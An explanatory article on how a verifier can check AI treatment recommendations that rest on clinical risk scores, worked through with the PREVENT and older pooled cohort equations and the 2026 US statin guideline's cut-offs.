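# Checking treatment recommendations that depend on risk scores and cut-offs

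## How a risk score leads to a treatment recommendation

A clinical risk score is a number calculated from a patient's data, such as age, blood pressure and past illnesses, using a published rule. Doctors use it to estimate the patient's chance of a specific event, such as a stroke within ten years. Many clinical guidelines set a cut-off, or threshold, and recommend or suggest a treatment for patients whose score reaches it. American doctors rely largely on such cut-offs to decide who should take a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol). Doctors in many countries use a stroke score to decide which patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, should take drugs that prevent blood clots.

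AI systems now also recommend treatments based on risk scores. Judging a whole recommendation is difficult, and two good doctors may disagree about it. The score is easier to check, because a verifier (a person, a program or another model) can recompute it from the patient's data and see whether it reaches the cut-off. This makes the score a checkable intermediate, a step between patient data and recommendation that someone can test separately. The value of this test depends on where the score and the cut-off came from.

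### Points scores, risk equations and validation

A points score, such as CHA2DS2-VASc for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, adds whole points for each condition the patient has, and a doctor can do the sum in her head. To convert the total into a probability of stroke, she has to look up how often people with that total went on to have strokes in a group that researchers followed.

A risk equation calculates the probability directly, typically by multiplying each of the patient's values by a coefficient, adding the products and converting the sum into a percentage. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's set of equations for cardiovascular risk, uses age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current medication. Its developers fitted the equations to data from about 3.3 million US adults and tested them on roughly as many others, according to *Guideline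 on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which now governs statin treatment in the United States.

That second step is validation. A score tends to perform well on the patients used to develop it, so researchers test it on other people, ideally a sample from the population where doctors will use it, as *Model-Based ROC Curve* describes. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an equation for predicting narrowed coronary arteries in people with stable chest pain, which was developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its estimates were too high overall and too extreme. Re-estimating the coefficients on the Innsbruck data brought the estimates closer to what had happened there. "Validated" therefore means validated in certain people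 at a certain time, and a verifier who sees the word in an AI's answer can reasonably ask which people the score was tested on.

### Ranking people and getting their risk right

Validation studies measure two properties of a risk score that are easy to confuse, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the C-statistic. Among all pairs of one person who had the event and one who did not, this is the share in which the person who had the event had the higher score. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the share of people who go on to have the event. If the score gives a hundred people a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have it.

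An invented example shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose a score sorts 1,000 people into three groups.

| Predicted risk for each person | People | Events predicted | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 6 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The score ranks people well. Groups with higher predictions have more events per head, and the C-statistic, counting ties as half, is 0.79. But the score predicts 82 events and only 41 happen, so its estimates are twice the true risk. If a guideline recommends a drug at a predicted risk of 10% or more, doctors will offer it to 400 people, of whom only the top 100 have a true risk that high. Halving every estimate would reduce the 400 to 100 and leave the C-statistic unchanged. A verifier who recomputes the score for someone in the middle group won't detect the error, because the result will be 10% each time although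 the person's true risk is 5%.

Two risk scores can rank people almost equally well but put very different numbers of them at or above a cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British equations for ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. The C-statistic, which measures ranking, was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the NICE version of the older Framingham equation. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while the Framingham version overestimated risk. With QRISK2, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 reached the 20% cut-off then in use, compared with 206 with the Framingham version.

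### What a guideline attaches to a cut-off

A guideline does more than draw a line. It attaches an action to the line and grades how strongly it recommends that action. In US cardiology the grade is the class of recommendation, and the wording follows from it. The American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies* (2019) gives writing committees these meanings and set phrases, among others:

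| Class | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefit greatly outweighs risk | "is recommended" |
| 2a | Benefit most likely outweighs risk | "is reasonable" |
| 2b | Unknown whether benefit outweighs risk | "may be reasonable" |
| 3: No benefit | Benefit and risk equally likely | "is not recommended" |
| 3: Harm | Risk outweighs benefit | "causes harm" |

Committees grade the quality of the evidence separately, and a recommendation of any class can have any level of evidence. For example, a class 1 recommendation may rest on expert consensus where nobody has run a trial.

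A guideline can recommend the same treatment more or less strongly depending on the risk score. The 2026 US guideline gives statins a class 1 recommendation at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and a weaker class 2a recommendation from 3% to just under 5%. An AI that tells someone at 4% that he "should" take a statin may overstate the guideline even if it has the score and the cut-off right.

### Where cut-offs come from

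The standard account of why a cut-off lies at one figure and not another goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who published it in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease, or will have an event. Let B be the net benefit of treatment to a person who does have it: how much better off that person is treated than untreated, side effects included. Let H be the net harm to a person who does not, who gets only the side effects. Nobody knows in advance which kind of person the patient is, so the expected gain from treating is *p* × B and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × H. The gain is larger when

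*p* > H / (B + H).

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, but if the benefit is much larger, a small probability of disease is enough to justify treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria on modest suspicion, because it kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

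Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the formula to ADNEX, an equation that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the risk of death or severe illness at 95% for a woman whose cancer goes undetected and 15% for one whose cancer is found and treated, so B is 80 percentage points. They put the same risk at 5% for a woman who has surgery for a tumour that turns out to be benign, so H is 5 percentage points. The threshold is 5 / (80 + 5), or about 6%.

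Of 1,000 women who each have a 6% risk of cancer, 60 have it. Intervening in all 1,000 would prevent death or severe illness in about 48 of those 60 and cause it in 47 of the other 940. At a 10% risk, it would prevent death or severe illness in 80 women and cause it in 45, and at 2% the figures would be 16 and 49.

Statins and anticoagulants are given to prevent a future event, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that careless use of the formula counts that event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. To avoid this, they calculate the threshold by dividing the harm from treatment by the share of events it prevents. (The original formula gives the same answer if the event counts as one unit of harm. B is then the share prevented minus the side effects, H is the side effects, and B + H is the share prevented.) In their example, a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people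 who had already had a clot in a vein or lung, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%, while bleeding rose by 4.8 percentage points. By this calculation, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of another clot exceeds 4.8 / 81.2, or 5.9%. Counting the event twice gives a threshold of 83%, which no doctor follows.

The same trial data give different treatment thresholds depending on how bad a bleed is considered relative to a clot. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. At the extreme, some people would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

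The US statin rule has a similar basis. Blumenthal and colleagues set the lower cut-off at 3% because, at about that risk, taking a moderate-intensity statin for ten years prevents as many heart attacks and strokes as it causes new cases of diabetes. They assume that the drug prevents 35% of heart attacks and strokes, so about 95 people must take it for each one prevented and each case of diabetes caused. They acknowledge that the two outcomes differ in severity. Someone who thought a heart attack twice as bad as a diagnosis of diabetes would, by the same arithmetic, set the cut-off at 1.5%.

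So a cut-off contains a judgement about how to trade one harm against another, and respectable bodies make it differently. Wynants and colleagues point out that the US cardiology societies lowered their cut-offs for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, afterwards raised its own. They also show that using data to find the ADNEX cut-off that misclassifies the fewest women gives 31%, five times the figure from the worked example, because counting errors treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that guideline writers often choose a memorable figure over the best one, to the detriment of some patients whose risk falls between the two.

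The formula also assumes that the probability is right. If a score overestimates everyone's risk by a factor of two, a 6% cut-off will send people for surgery at a true risk of 3%, where the expected harm is about twice the expected benefit. Confirming that a score passed a cut-off doesn't tell a verifier whether the score is well calibrated or the cut-off well chosen.

### Six claims inside one recommendation

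Suppose an AI system reads a patient's notes and writes that his ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is 6.2%, so he should start a moderate-intensity statin. The sentence holds together only if six things are true:

1. The patient is in scope: the score and the guideline's recommendation are meant for people like him.
2. The inputs are right.
3. The formula is the right one, in the right version.
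4. The arithmetic is right.
5. The score reaches the cut-off.
6. The guideline ties this action to that cut-off.

Calculating the risk score and comparing it with the cut-off require only arithmetic, so anyone with the inputs and the published formula can repeat both steps without medical training.

The statin guideline calls for the PREVENT equation that predicts ASCVD (atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, chiefly heart attack and stroke caused by narrowed arteries). PREVENT also has separate equations for heart failure and for cardiovascular disease as a whole, so a reviewer should read the guideline to confirm which one applies. For the same person, PREVENT's estimates are generally 40% to 50% lower than those from the older US equations it replaced. An AI that compares a result from the old equations with the new cut-offs can therefore recommend a statin to someone for whom the guideline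 doesn't recommend one, even if its arithmetic is correct.

A careful reader can also check whether the guideline ties the action to the cut-off. This requires finding the current edition, the passage for this group of patients, the class of recommendation and any conditions. Occasionally a passage is ambiguous and a clinician has to interpret it.

Most inputs are plain facts, but some require clinical judgement. A record may hold four blood pressure readings from one month, or a note that says "possible diabetes" with no follow-up, and a clinician has to decide which reading to use and whether the man has diabetes. Checking whether he is within PREVENT's scope also involves both facts and judgement. His age and his level of LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins chiefly lower, are facts. But a doctor may need to decide whether an episode of chest pain nine years ago means that he already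 has heart disease, which would take him out of scope. The equation doesn't detect such exclusions. Blumenthal and colleagues advise against using general-population risk tools in people with an inherited form of very high cholesterol, yet PREVENT would still return a percentage for many of them.

If all six claims on the list are true, the guideline recommends a statin for people with this man's score, but it does not follow that he should take one. The guideline states that such documents "should not replace clinical judgment", and it recommends that doctor and patient discuss side effects, interactions with other drugs, cost and the patient's preferences before deciding. For example, all six claims could be true of a man of 76 with advanced cancer who would not benefit from the drug.

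A failed check also doesn't prove the advice wrong. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the American Heart Association's short summary of the rule, recommends a statin for people with an LDL cholesterol of 190 mg/dL or more, whatever their estimated risk. If an AI recommends a statin for such a patient because of a score it miscalculated, or should never have calculated, the recommendation is correct but the reasons are wrong. The verifier should report the error in the reasons without judging whether the recommendation is right.

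### Checking long answers

The split into six matters most when the advice sits inside a long answer. Such an answer mixes textbook statements, case details, numbers and advice, and few doctors have time to check it line by line. Researchers who automate this checking usually start by breaking the text into atomic claims, which each state one proposition. For example, *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which covers biomedical answers in general rather than risk scores, turns an answer into short triples such as "ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding". A model then labels each triple as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it or neither. *MedProbeBench* (2026) does the same to guideline text and keeps numerical values exactly as written.

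These methods work well for general statements about medicine but poorly for statements about a particular patient, since no textbook or journal contains his ten-year risk. The grading instructions in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) class claims about medicine as checkable and claims about the case at hand as not checkable. Where an answer applies a general clinical statement to the patient, the extractor rewrites it in general form. Under that rule, "he should start a statin" would probably become something like "adults with a ten-year risk of 5% or more should start a statin", which is the last of the six claims. This version omits the man's age, his blood pressure, the choice of equation and the 6.2% score, so an error in the score would go unnoticed.

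Coarser splitting can hide which part of a claim is wrong. For answers about patient cases, *MedSNIP* (2026) keeps a causal chain together as one claim, so "his risk is 6.2%, therefore he needs a statin" would get a single verdict covering both the risk figure and the recommendation.

Unlike most statements about a case, a risk score can be checked against a public rule. A short program can check the arithmetic and the comparison with the cut-off in well under a second, and a careful reader without a medical degree can usually check which version of the formula applies and what the guideline says. The doctor can then spend time on interpreting an old chest pain or a doubtful diagnosis of diabetes, and on what the patient wants.

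## Statins in the United States: recomputing PREVENT and applying the 2026 cut-offs

In March 2026 eleven American medical societies, led by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, replaced the 2018 US cholesterol guideline. They changed the equation that estimates a patient's risk, lowered the cut-offs and added a second estimate, of risk over thirty years. Because years of medical writing describe the old rule, an AI system can easily combine the equation from one guideline with the cut-off from the other. A verifier therefore needs the exact text of the new rule as well as the equation.

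### What the guideline recommends at each level of risk

The rule covers adults aged 30 to 79 who have LDL cholesterol between 70 and 189 mg/dL, no ASCVD and no subclinical atherosclerosis (narrowing of the arteries that shows on a scan but has caused no illness). For these people, Blumenthal and colleagues give a class 1 recommendation to estimate ten-year risk with the PREVENT equation for ASCVD and to sort patients into four categories.

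| Ten-year risk | Category | Advice | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Counselling on diet and other habits | 1 |
| Below 3%, but LDL of 160 to 189 mg/dL or thirty-year risk of 10% or more (ages 30 to 59) | Low | Moderate-intensity statin is reasonable | 2a |
| 3% to below 5% | Borderline | Moderate-intensity statin is reasonable | 2a |
| 5% to below 10% | Intermediate | At least a moderate-intensity statin is recommended | 1 |
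| 10% or more | High | High-intensity statin is recommended | 1 |

A moderate-intensity statin lowers LDL cholesterol by 30% to 49%, and a high-intensity one by at least 50%. The evidence for the second row is the weakest. Nobody has run a trial of statins in people with a ten-year risk below 3%, because it would take decades to show an effect. The guideline relies instead on evidence that damage builds up with years of exposure to cholesterol.

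The guideline's numbered recommendations for borderline and high risk apply to adults who have already decided with their doctor to start treatment, so strictly speaking they grade the choice of drug strength rather than the decision to start. Someone who read only the high-risk recommendation could conclude that the guideline never recommends starting a statin at a risk of 12%. Khan and Eaton resolve this in their summary, which recommends starting treatment at both intermediate and high risk.

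The guideline is also inconsistent about the age limit of 30 to 59. In its opening table of new recommendations, the limit seems to apply only to the thirty-year estimate, so an LDL of 160 to 189 would justify a statin in any low-risk adult. In the full recommendation, the limit applies to both the thirty-year estimate and the LDL criterion. A woman of 62 with an LDL of about 170 could have a ten-year risk of 2.6% if her blood pressure is low and she doesn't smoke. A statin is reasonable for her under the opening table, but her LDL doesn't qualify her under the full recommendation. Khan and Eaton's text follows the full recommendation, and a verifier should probably do the same and mention the conflict.

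Two further steps can change the decision after the score is calculated. For people at borderline risk, the guideline suggests considering "risk enhancers" that the equation leaves out, such as a parent's early heart attack or rheumatoid arthritis. If the decision is still uncertain at borderline or intermediate risk, the guideline recommends a scan that measures calcium in the coronary arteries. Any calcium is a class 1 reason to start treatment. If there is none, it is reasonable to wait and repeat the scan in three to seven years if the patient would rather avoid drugs, doesn't smoke, and has none of a few other high-risk conditions. An AI that advises against a statin for a man at 6% may therefore be following the guideline, and a reviewer who checked only the cut-off would wrongly count that advice as an error.

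### Statins that need no score

People with an LDL of 190 mg/dL or more qualify for a statin whatever their estimated risk, and so do several other groups. The guideline gives a class 1 recommendation to statins for adults who already have ASCVD and for people aged 40 to 75 who have diabetes, or who have HIV and are on stable treatment. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) also lists chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or higher at ages 40 to 75 as a class 1 indication, but excludes people on dialysis who aren't already taking a statin.

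Under the guideline, starting treatment is class 3 (no benefit) for adults who have an untreated LDL below 70 mg/dL, non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL) below 100 mg/dL, and no other risk factors. Stopping a preventive statin is class 2b (may be reasonable) for people expected to live less than a year.

The guideline still uses PREVENT in people with diabetes, kidney disease or HIV, to find those who may benefit from stronger treatment. If an AI calculates a risk of 4% for a man of 50 with diabetes, the figure may affect which dose of statin he should take, but it doesn't decide whether he should take one.

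### The PREVENT equation

PREVENT converts a weighted sum, *x*, into a probability:

risk = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, reproduces the coefficients. The table below gives those for ten-year ASCVD risk, rounded to four decimal places. Cholesterol is in mmol/L (mg/dL multiplied by 0.02586). SBP is systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, and eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Yes-or-no items count as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

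| Term | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.8200 | −3.5007 |
| *a* = (age − 55) / 10 | 0.7199 | 0.7100 |
| *c* = non-HDL cholesterol − 3.5 | 0.1177 | 0.1659 |
| *h* = (HDL cholesterol − 1.3) / 0.3 | −0.1512 | −0.1144 |
| (lower of SBP and 110, minus 110) / 20 | −0.0835 | −0.2837 |
| *s* = (higher of SBP and 110, minus 130) / 20 | 0.3593 | 0.3240 |
| Diabetes | 0.8349 | 0.7190 |
| Current smoking | 0.4831 | 0.3957 |
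| *k* = (lower of eGFR and 60, minus 60) / −15 | 0.4865 | 0.3690 |
| (higher of eGFR and 60, minus 90) / −15 | 0.0398 | 0.0204 |
| Blood pressure drug | 0.2265 | 0.2037 |
| Statin | −0.0592 | −0.0866 |
| Blood pressure drug × *s* | −0.0396 | −0.0323 |
| Statin × *c* | 0.0844 | 0.1146 |
| *a* × *c* | −0.0568 | −0.0300 |
| *a* × *h* | 0.0326 | 0.0233 |
| *a* × *s* | −0.1036 | −0.0927 |
| *a* × diabetes | −0.2418 | −0.2019 |
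| *a* × smoking | −0.0791 | −0.0971 |
| *a* × *k* | −0.1671 | −0.1217 |

The constant sets the risk for a reference person who is 55 years old, with a systolic pressure of 130, an eGFR of 90, ordinary cholesterol and none of the yes-or-no items. For a man, that risk is 2.9%, and the other terms raise or lower it. Blood pressure and kidney function have two terms each because the effect of systolic pressure changes at 110 and the effect of eGFR changes at 60. The last six terms reduce the effect of most risk factors as people get older. The thirty-year equation has the same form, with different coefficients and an extra term for age squared.

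Body mass index does not appear in the table, but secondary accounts disagree about whether the ten-year ASCVD estimate uses it. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, list it among the inputs. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* puts it only in the separate heart failure equation, and the published coefficients confirm this. The confusion is understandable because, according to the American Heart Association's answers to common questions about PREVENT, its online calculator gives no result without body mass index, even though the ASCVD formula does not use it.

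Body mass index helps show whether the PREVENT equations apply to a patient. According to MDCalc, the developers excluded people with an index below 18.5 or of 40 and above. The equations cover ages 30 to 79 for ten-year risk and 30 to 59 for thirty-year risk. If any required value is missing or out of range, the official calculator gives no estimate. The American Heart Association says a doctor could enter the closest permitted value instead, but warns that the result may be too high or too low. Someone working directly from the formula will get a percentage for an 85-year-old man without any warning, so a verifier has to check the limits separately.

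PREVENT also has more than one correct version, because some inputs are optional: haemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months), protein in the urine, and a deprivation index based on the patient's zip code. Blumenthal and colleagues want doctors to include these when they are available. *ascvd_10y_prevent*, a published function for the statistics language R, runs the base version shown above unless the user supplies one of them. An AI and a verifier can therefore get different percentages from the same record without either making a mistake, so each should state which version it used.

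### One man, step by step

This example uses an invented patient, a white man of 60. His total cholesterol is 210 mg/dL, his HDL is 45 and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are 150. His systolic pressure is 134. He doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no medication. His blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 1.0 mg/dL.

LDL comes first because it determines whether he is in scope. Laboratories usually calculate it from the other blood fats instead of measuring it. The traditional Friedewald formula subtracts HDL and a fifth of the triglycerides from total cholesterol, giving 210 − 45 − 30 = 135 mg/dL. The guideline now recommends two newer formulas over this one, which could matter for someone with an LDL close to 160 or 190 but not for him.

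Kidney function also has to be calculated. Doctors rarely measure filtration directly, and laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* uses the 2021 version of the CKD-EPI formula, as PREVENT's developers did. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age,

which gives 142 × 0.881 × 0.689, or 86. The earlier version, from 2009, gives 81, and the difference changes his ten-year risk by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

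The choice of eGFR formula matters more near 60, the cut-off for stage 3 kidney disease. With a creatinine of 1.35, his eGFR would be 60 by the 2021 formula and 57 by the 2009 formula. If the lower value persisted for three months, it would count as stage 3 disease, and he would qualify for a statin regardless of his risk score. A verifier who finds an eGFR in the notes should therefore look for the creatinine value used to calculate it.

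With these values, PREVENT works out as follows.

| Term | Value | Contribution to *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −3.5007 |
| Age | (60 − 55) / 10 = 0.5 | 0.3550 |
| Non-HDL cholesterol | 4.2669 − 3.5 = 0.7669 | 0.1272 |
| HDL cholesterol | (1.1637 − 1.3) / 0.3 = −0.4543 | 0.0520 |
| Systolic pressure | (134 − 130) / 20 = 0.2 | 0.0648 |
| eGFR | (86 − 90) / −15 = 0.2667 | 0.0054 |
| Age × non-HDL | 0.5 × 0.7669 = 0.3835 | −0.0115 |
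| Age × HDL | 0.5 × −0.4543 = −0.2272 | −0.0053 |
| Age × pressure | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.0093 |

The sum is −2.922. Since e^−2.922 is 0.0538, the risk is 0.0538 / 1.0538, or 5.1%. He is at intermediate risk, and the guideline recommends at least a moderate-intensity statin.

Some mistakes in this calculation are obvious, such as entering his cholesterol in mg/dL without converting it, which gives a risk of almost 100%. Others give believable numbers. The official calculator shows total cardiovascular risk by default, which adds heart failure to ASCVD, and his is 7.5%. That is also the cut-off at which the 2025 US blood pressure guideline recommends drugs for people with mildly raised pressure like his, and it was the statin cut-off in the 2018 guideline. An AI could mistakenly compare his total cardiovascular risk with the 2018 statin cut-off and still appear to have checked the recommendation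 properly.

Another mistake is to estimate how much a statin would help this man by comparing his PREVENT risk with and without the statin input. The American Heart Association warns that the equations are not meant to calculate the change in risk from treatment. The statin input describes people who were already taking the drug when researchers began to follow them. For this man, the two statin terms almost cancel out, so his risk is 5.1% either way, although the guideline assumes that a moderate-intensity statin prevents about a third of heart attacks and strokes.

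Suppose the same man is 45, with the same blood pressure and laboratory results. His eGFR rises to 95 because the formula includes age. His ten-year risk is 1.9%, well below every ten-year cut-off, but his thirty-year risk is 12.4%. A moderate-intensity statin is reasonable for him (class 2a). If an AI suggests one and the verifier recomputes only the ten-year risk, the verifier will reject advice that agrees with the guideline.

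### The older equation and the wrong cut-off

The 2018 guideline used the pooled cohort equations (PCE). According to *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023), the PCE were derived from five long-running studies with fewer than 25,000 participants in all. The youngest participants were 40. The PCE have separate equations for white women, white men, Black women and Black men, and none of them includes kidney function or statin treatment.

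Their form is different too. For white men it is

risk = 1 − 0.9144^exp(*y* − 61.18),

where 0.9144 is the chance that an average participant would go ten years without an event and 61.18 is the average value of *y*. For a man who doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no blood pressure drug, with cholesterol in mg/dL,

*y* = 12.344 ln(age) + 11.853 ln(total cholesterol) − 2.664 ln(age) ln(total cholesterol) − 7.990 ln(HDL) + 1.769 ln(age) ln(HDL) + 1.764 ln(SBP).

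Smoking adds 7.837 − 1.795 ln(age), and diabetes adds 0.658. If the man takes a blood pressure drug, the last coefficient becomes 1.797.

For the man of 60, *y* is 61.393, which is 0.213 above the average. Since exp(0.213) is 1.237, his estimated risk is 1 − 0.9144^1.237, or 10.5%. The equation for Black men would give 9.3% on the same values. PREVENT does not use race, so it gives 5.1% in both cases.

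So the older equation gives this man about twice the risk. The 2018 guideline classified risk as low below 5%, borderline from 5%, intermediate from 7.5% and high from 20%. The table compares each equation's result for him, at 60 and at 55, with both sets of cut-offs.

| Age, equation and result | By the 2026 cut-offs | By the 2018 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 60, PREVENT: 5.1% | Intermediate | Borderline |
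| 60, PCE: 10.5% | High | Intermediate |
| 55, PREVENT: 3.7% | Borderline | Low |
| 55, PCE: 7.0% | Intermediate | Borderline |

Each equation, used with its own cut-offs, puts him at intermediate risk at 60 and borderline risk at 55. Applying the new cut-offs to the old equation's score moves him up a category. At 60 he would get a recommendation for a high-intensity statin, and at 55 an AI would tell him that a statin "is recommended" when the guideline says only that one is reasonable. Applying the old cut-offs to the new equation's score moves him down a category. At 60 he would be at borderline risk, where the 2018 guideline gave statins only a class 2b recommendation, for people with additional risk factors. At 55 his score would not be a reason to take a statin.

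Using the wrong outcome can cause the same kind of error. The calculator shows total cardiovascular risk by default, which is 5.4% for him at 55, so an AI that used that figure would place him one category too high.

An equation and its cut-off belong together because the cut-off may allow for error in the equation. The expected benefit of a statin begins to exceed the harm at a risk of about 3%, but the 2013 guideline panel told doctors to begin considering statins at a predicted risk of 5% because it suspected that the PCE overestimated risk. The 2026 panel judged PREVENT accurate enough to do without that allowance and lowered the cut-off to 3%. MDCalc notes that nobody has yet tested the new cut-offs prospectively, by treating people according to them and following the results.

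If an AI reports a PCE figure, the verifier should calculate PREVENT from the patient's data rather than convert the figure using the table in the 2026 guideline. The table matches PCE and PREVENT ranges for groups of people. For example, a PCE result of 7.5% to 20% corresponds to a PREVENT result of 5% to 10%, but an individual patient's PREVENT result may fall outside the matching range. Diao and colleagues compared the two equations in US adults aged 40 to 75 without ASCVD and found that 78.2% stayed in the corresponding category, 13.5% moved to a lower one and 8.4% moved to a higher one. Conversion would therefore put more than one person in five in the wrong category.

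Copying the cut-offs carelessly can also cause errors. The guideline classes a risk of exactly 10% as high and exactly 5% as intermediate, but one MDCalc passage gives high risk as above 10%, and Spitz and colleagues describe intermediate risk as above 5%.

### How many adults the new rule affects

Published estimates of the guideline's effect range from 3 million fewer adults with a statin recommendation to nearly 25 million more. The estimates differ mostly because the analyses count different recommendations.

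Diao and colleagues used five rounds (2011 to 2023) of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests. Their sample had 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79, representing about 180 million. They applied the 2018 and 2026 rules to each person and counted everyone who already took a statin or qualified for one. When a value was outside an equation's range, they used the nearest permitted value, so they calculated scores for some people whom the official calculator would not score.

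In this analysis, class 1 meant a PCE risk of 7.5% or more under the old rule and a PREVENT risk of 5% or more under the new one. By that definition, the number of adults with a class 1 recommendation fell by 3.0 million. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the cut-off at 7.5% removed 10.4 million people, and lowering the cut-off to 5% restored 7.4 million. If every doctor used the new equation with the old cut-off, about 7.4 million adults would not get the class 1 recommendation that the 2026 guideline gives them.

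The number of people recommended statins fell by 5.3 million among those aged 40 to 75 but rose by 2.1 million among those aged 76 to 79, whom the 2018 risk cut-offs did not cover. It fell by 3.5 million among men and rose by 0.6 million among women. The share of Black adults recommended statins fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. Diao and colleagues think this probably reflects the removal of race from the equation. They are concerned because Black Americans already die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates and are less likely to receive recommended statins.

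Adding the class 2 recommendations reverses the result, and the total rises from 86.2 million to 107.0 million. Most of the increase comes from the thirty-year estimate, because more than half of adults aged 40 to 59 have a thirty-year risk of 10% or more. Nearly 80% of adults in their fifties meet at least one criterion for a statin, compared with 60% under the 2018 rule.

The highest estimate, by Sayed, Peterson and Navar, appeared in the cardiology journal *JACC* in August 2026. The American College of Cardiology summarises it in *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*. The researchers found that 41% of adults without ASCVD who were not taking any lipid-lowering drug would be eligible for "statin consideration" under the 2026 guideline, compared with 26% under the old one, an increase of nearly 25 million people. Because consideration includes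 the class 2 routes, this increase should be compared with the gain of 20.8 million, not the loss of 3.0 million. The main cause is again long-term risk. The researchers counted 16 million adults aged 30 to 59 with a thirty-year risk of 10% or more and a ten-year risk below 3%.

The two analyses give similar results once the roughly 39 million people who already take statins are removed from the totals of Diao and colleagues. That leaves about 47 million people eligible under the old guideline and 68 million under the new one. In the other analysis, if 15 percentage points amount to nearly 25 million people, the whole group numbered about 165 million, of whom roughly 43 million were eligible under the old guideline and 68 million under the new one. The old-guideline figures still differ by some four million. The analyses also cover different years, and Diao and colleagues include untreated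 people who already have ASCVD. The published percentages are too rounded to show how much each difference contributes.

| Analysis | Adults counted | Recommendations counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Ages 30 to 79, including statin users | Class 1 | 3.0 million fewer |
| Diao and colleagues | Ages 30 to 79, including statin users | Classes 1 and 2 | 20.8 million more |
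| American College of Cardiology | No ASCVD and no lipid-lowering drug | Classes 1 and 2 | Nearly 25 million more |
| Spitz and colleagues | Ages 30 to 79 with complete data | Classes 1 and 2 | 11.2 million more |

Spitz and colleagues found that eligibility rose from 39.8% to 54.3%, percentages close to those in the other analyses. Their count of newly eligible adults is much lower because they included only the 2,747 participants in the 2017 to 2020 survey who had complete data, who represent 77.8 million adults, less than half of the US population in that age range. The same percentage-point rise among the 180 million adults in the larger analysis would make about 26 million more people eligible.

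## Statins in the United States: what to do when an equation is miscalibrated

For the 60-year-old man in the worked example, PREVENT gives a ten-year risk of 5.1% and the PCE give 10.5%. A verifier who repeats the arithmetic will confirm both figures, but they can't both be right about how many men like him will have a heart attack or stroke. To find out which is closer, researchers follow large groups of people for years and compare the predictions with what happened.

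### How far the older equations overstate risk

Most of these comparisons suggest that the PCE overestimate risk for people today. Spitz and colleagues put the overestimate at 40% to 80%. HCPLive (2026), a medical news site, put it at about twofold in an interview with two members of the panel that wrote the 2026 guideline.

An error of this size changes what a cut-off means. If an equation's estimates are *k* times the true risk, a person who scores exactly at the cut-off has a true risk of

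cut-off / *k*.

The 2018 guideline recommended statins from a PCE risk of 7.5%. If the PCE overstate risk by 40% (*k* = 1.4), the true risk at that point is 5.4%. If they overstate it by 80%, the true risk is 4.2%, and if they double it, 3.8%. Doctors who followed the old rule were therefore recommending statins to people with a true risk of roughly 4% to 5%. The new class 1 cut-off of 5% on PREVENT may be no reduction in terms of true risk, even though it is well below 7.5%. This fits an analysis that HCPLive (2025) reported before the new guideline came out, in which a PREVENT cut-off of 4% most closely matched the PCE cut-off of 7.5%.

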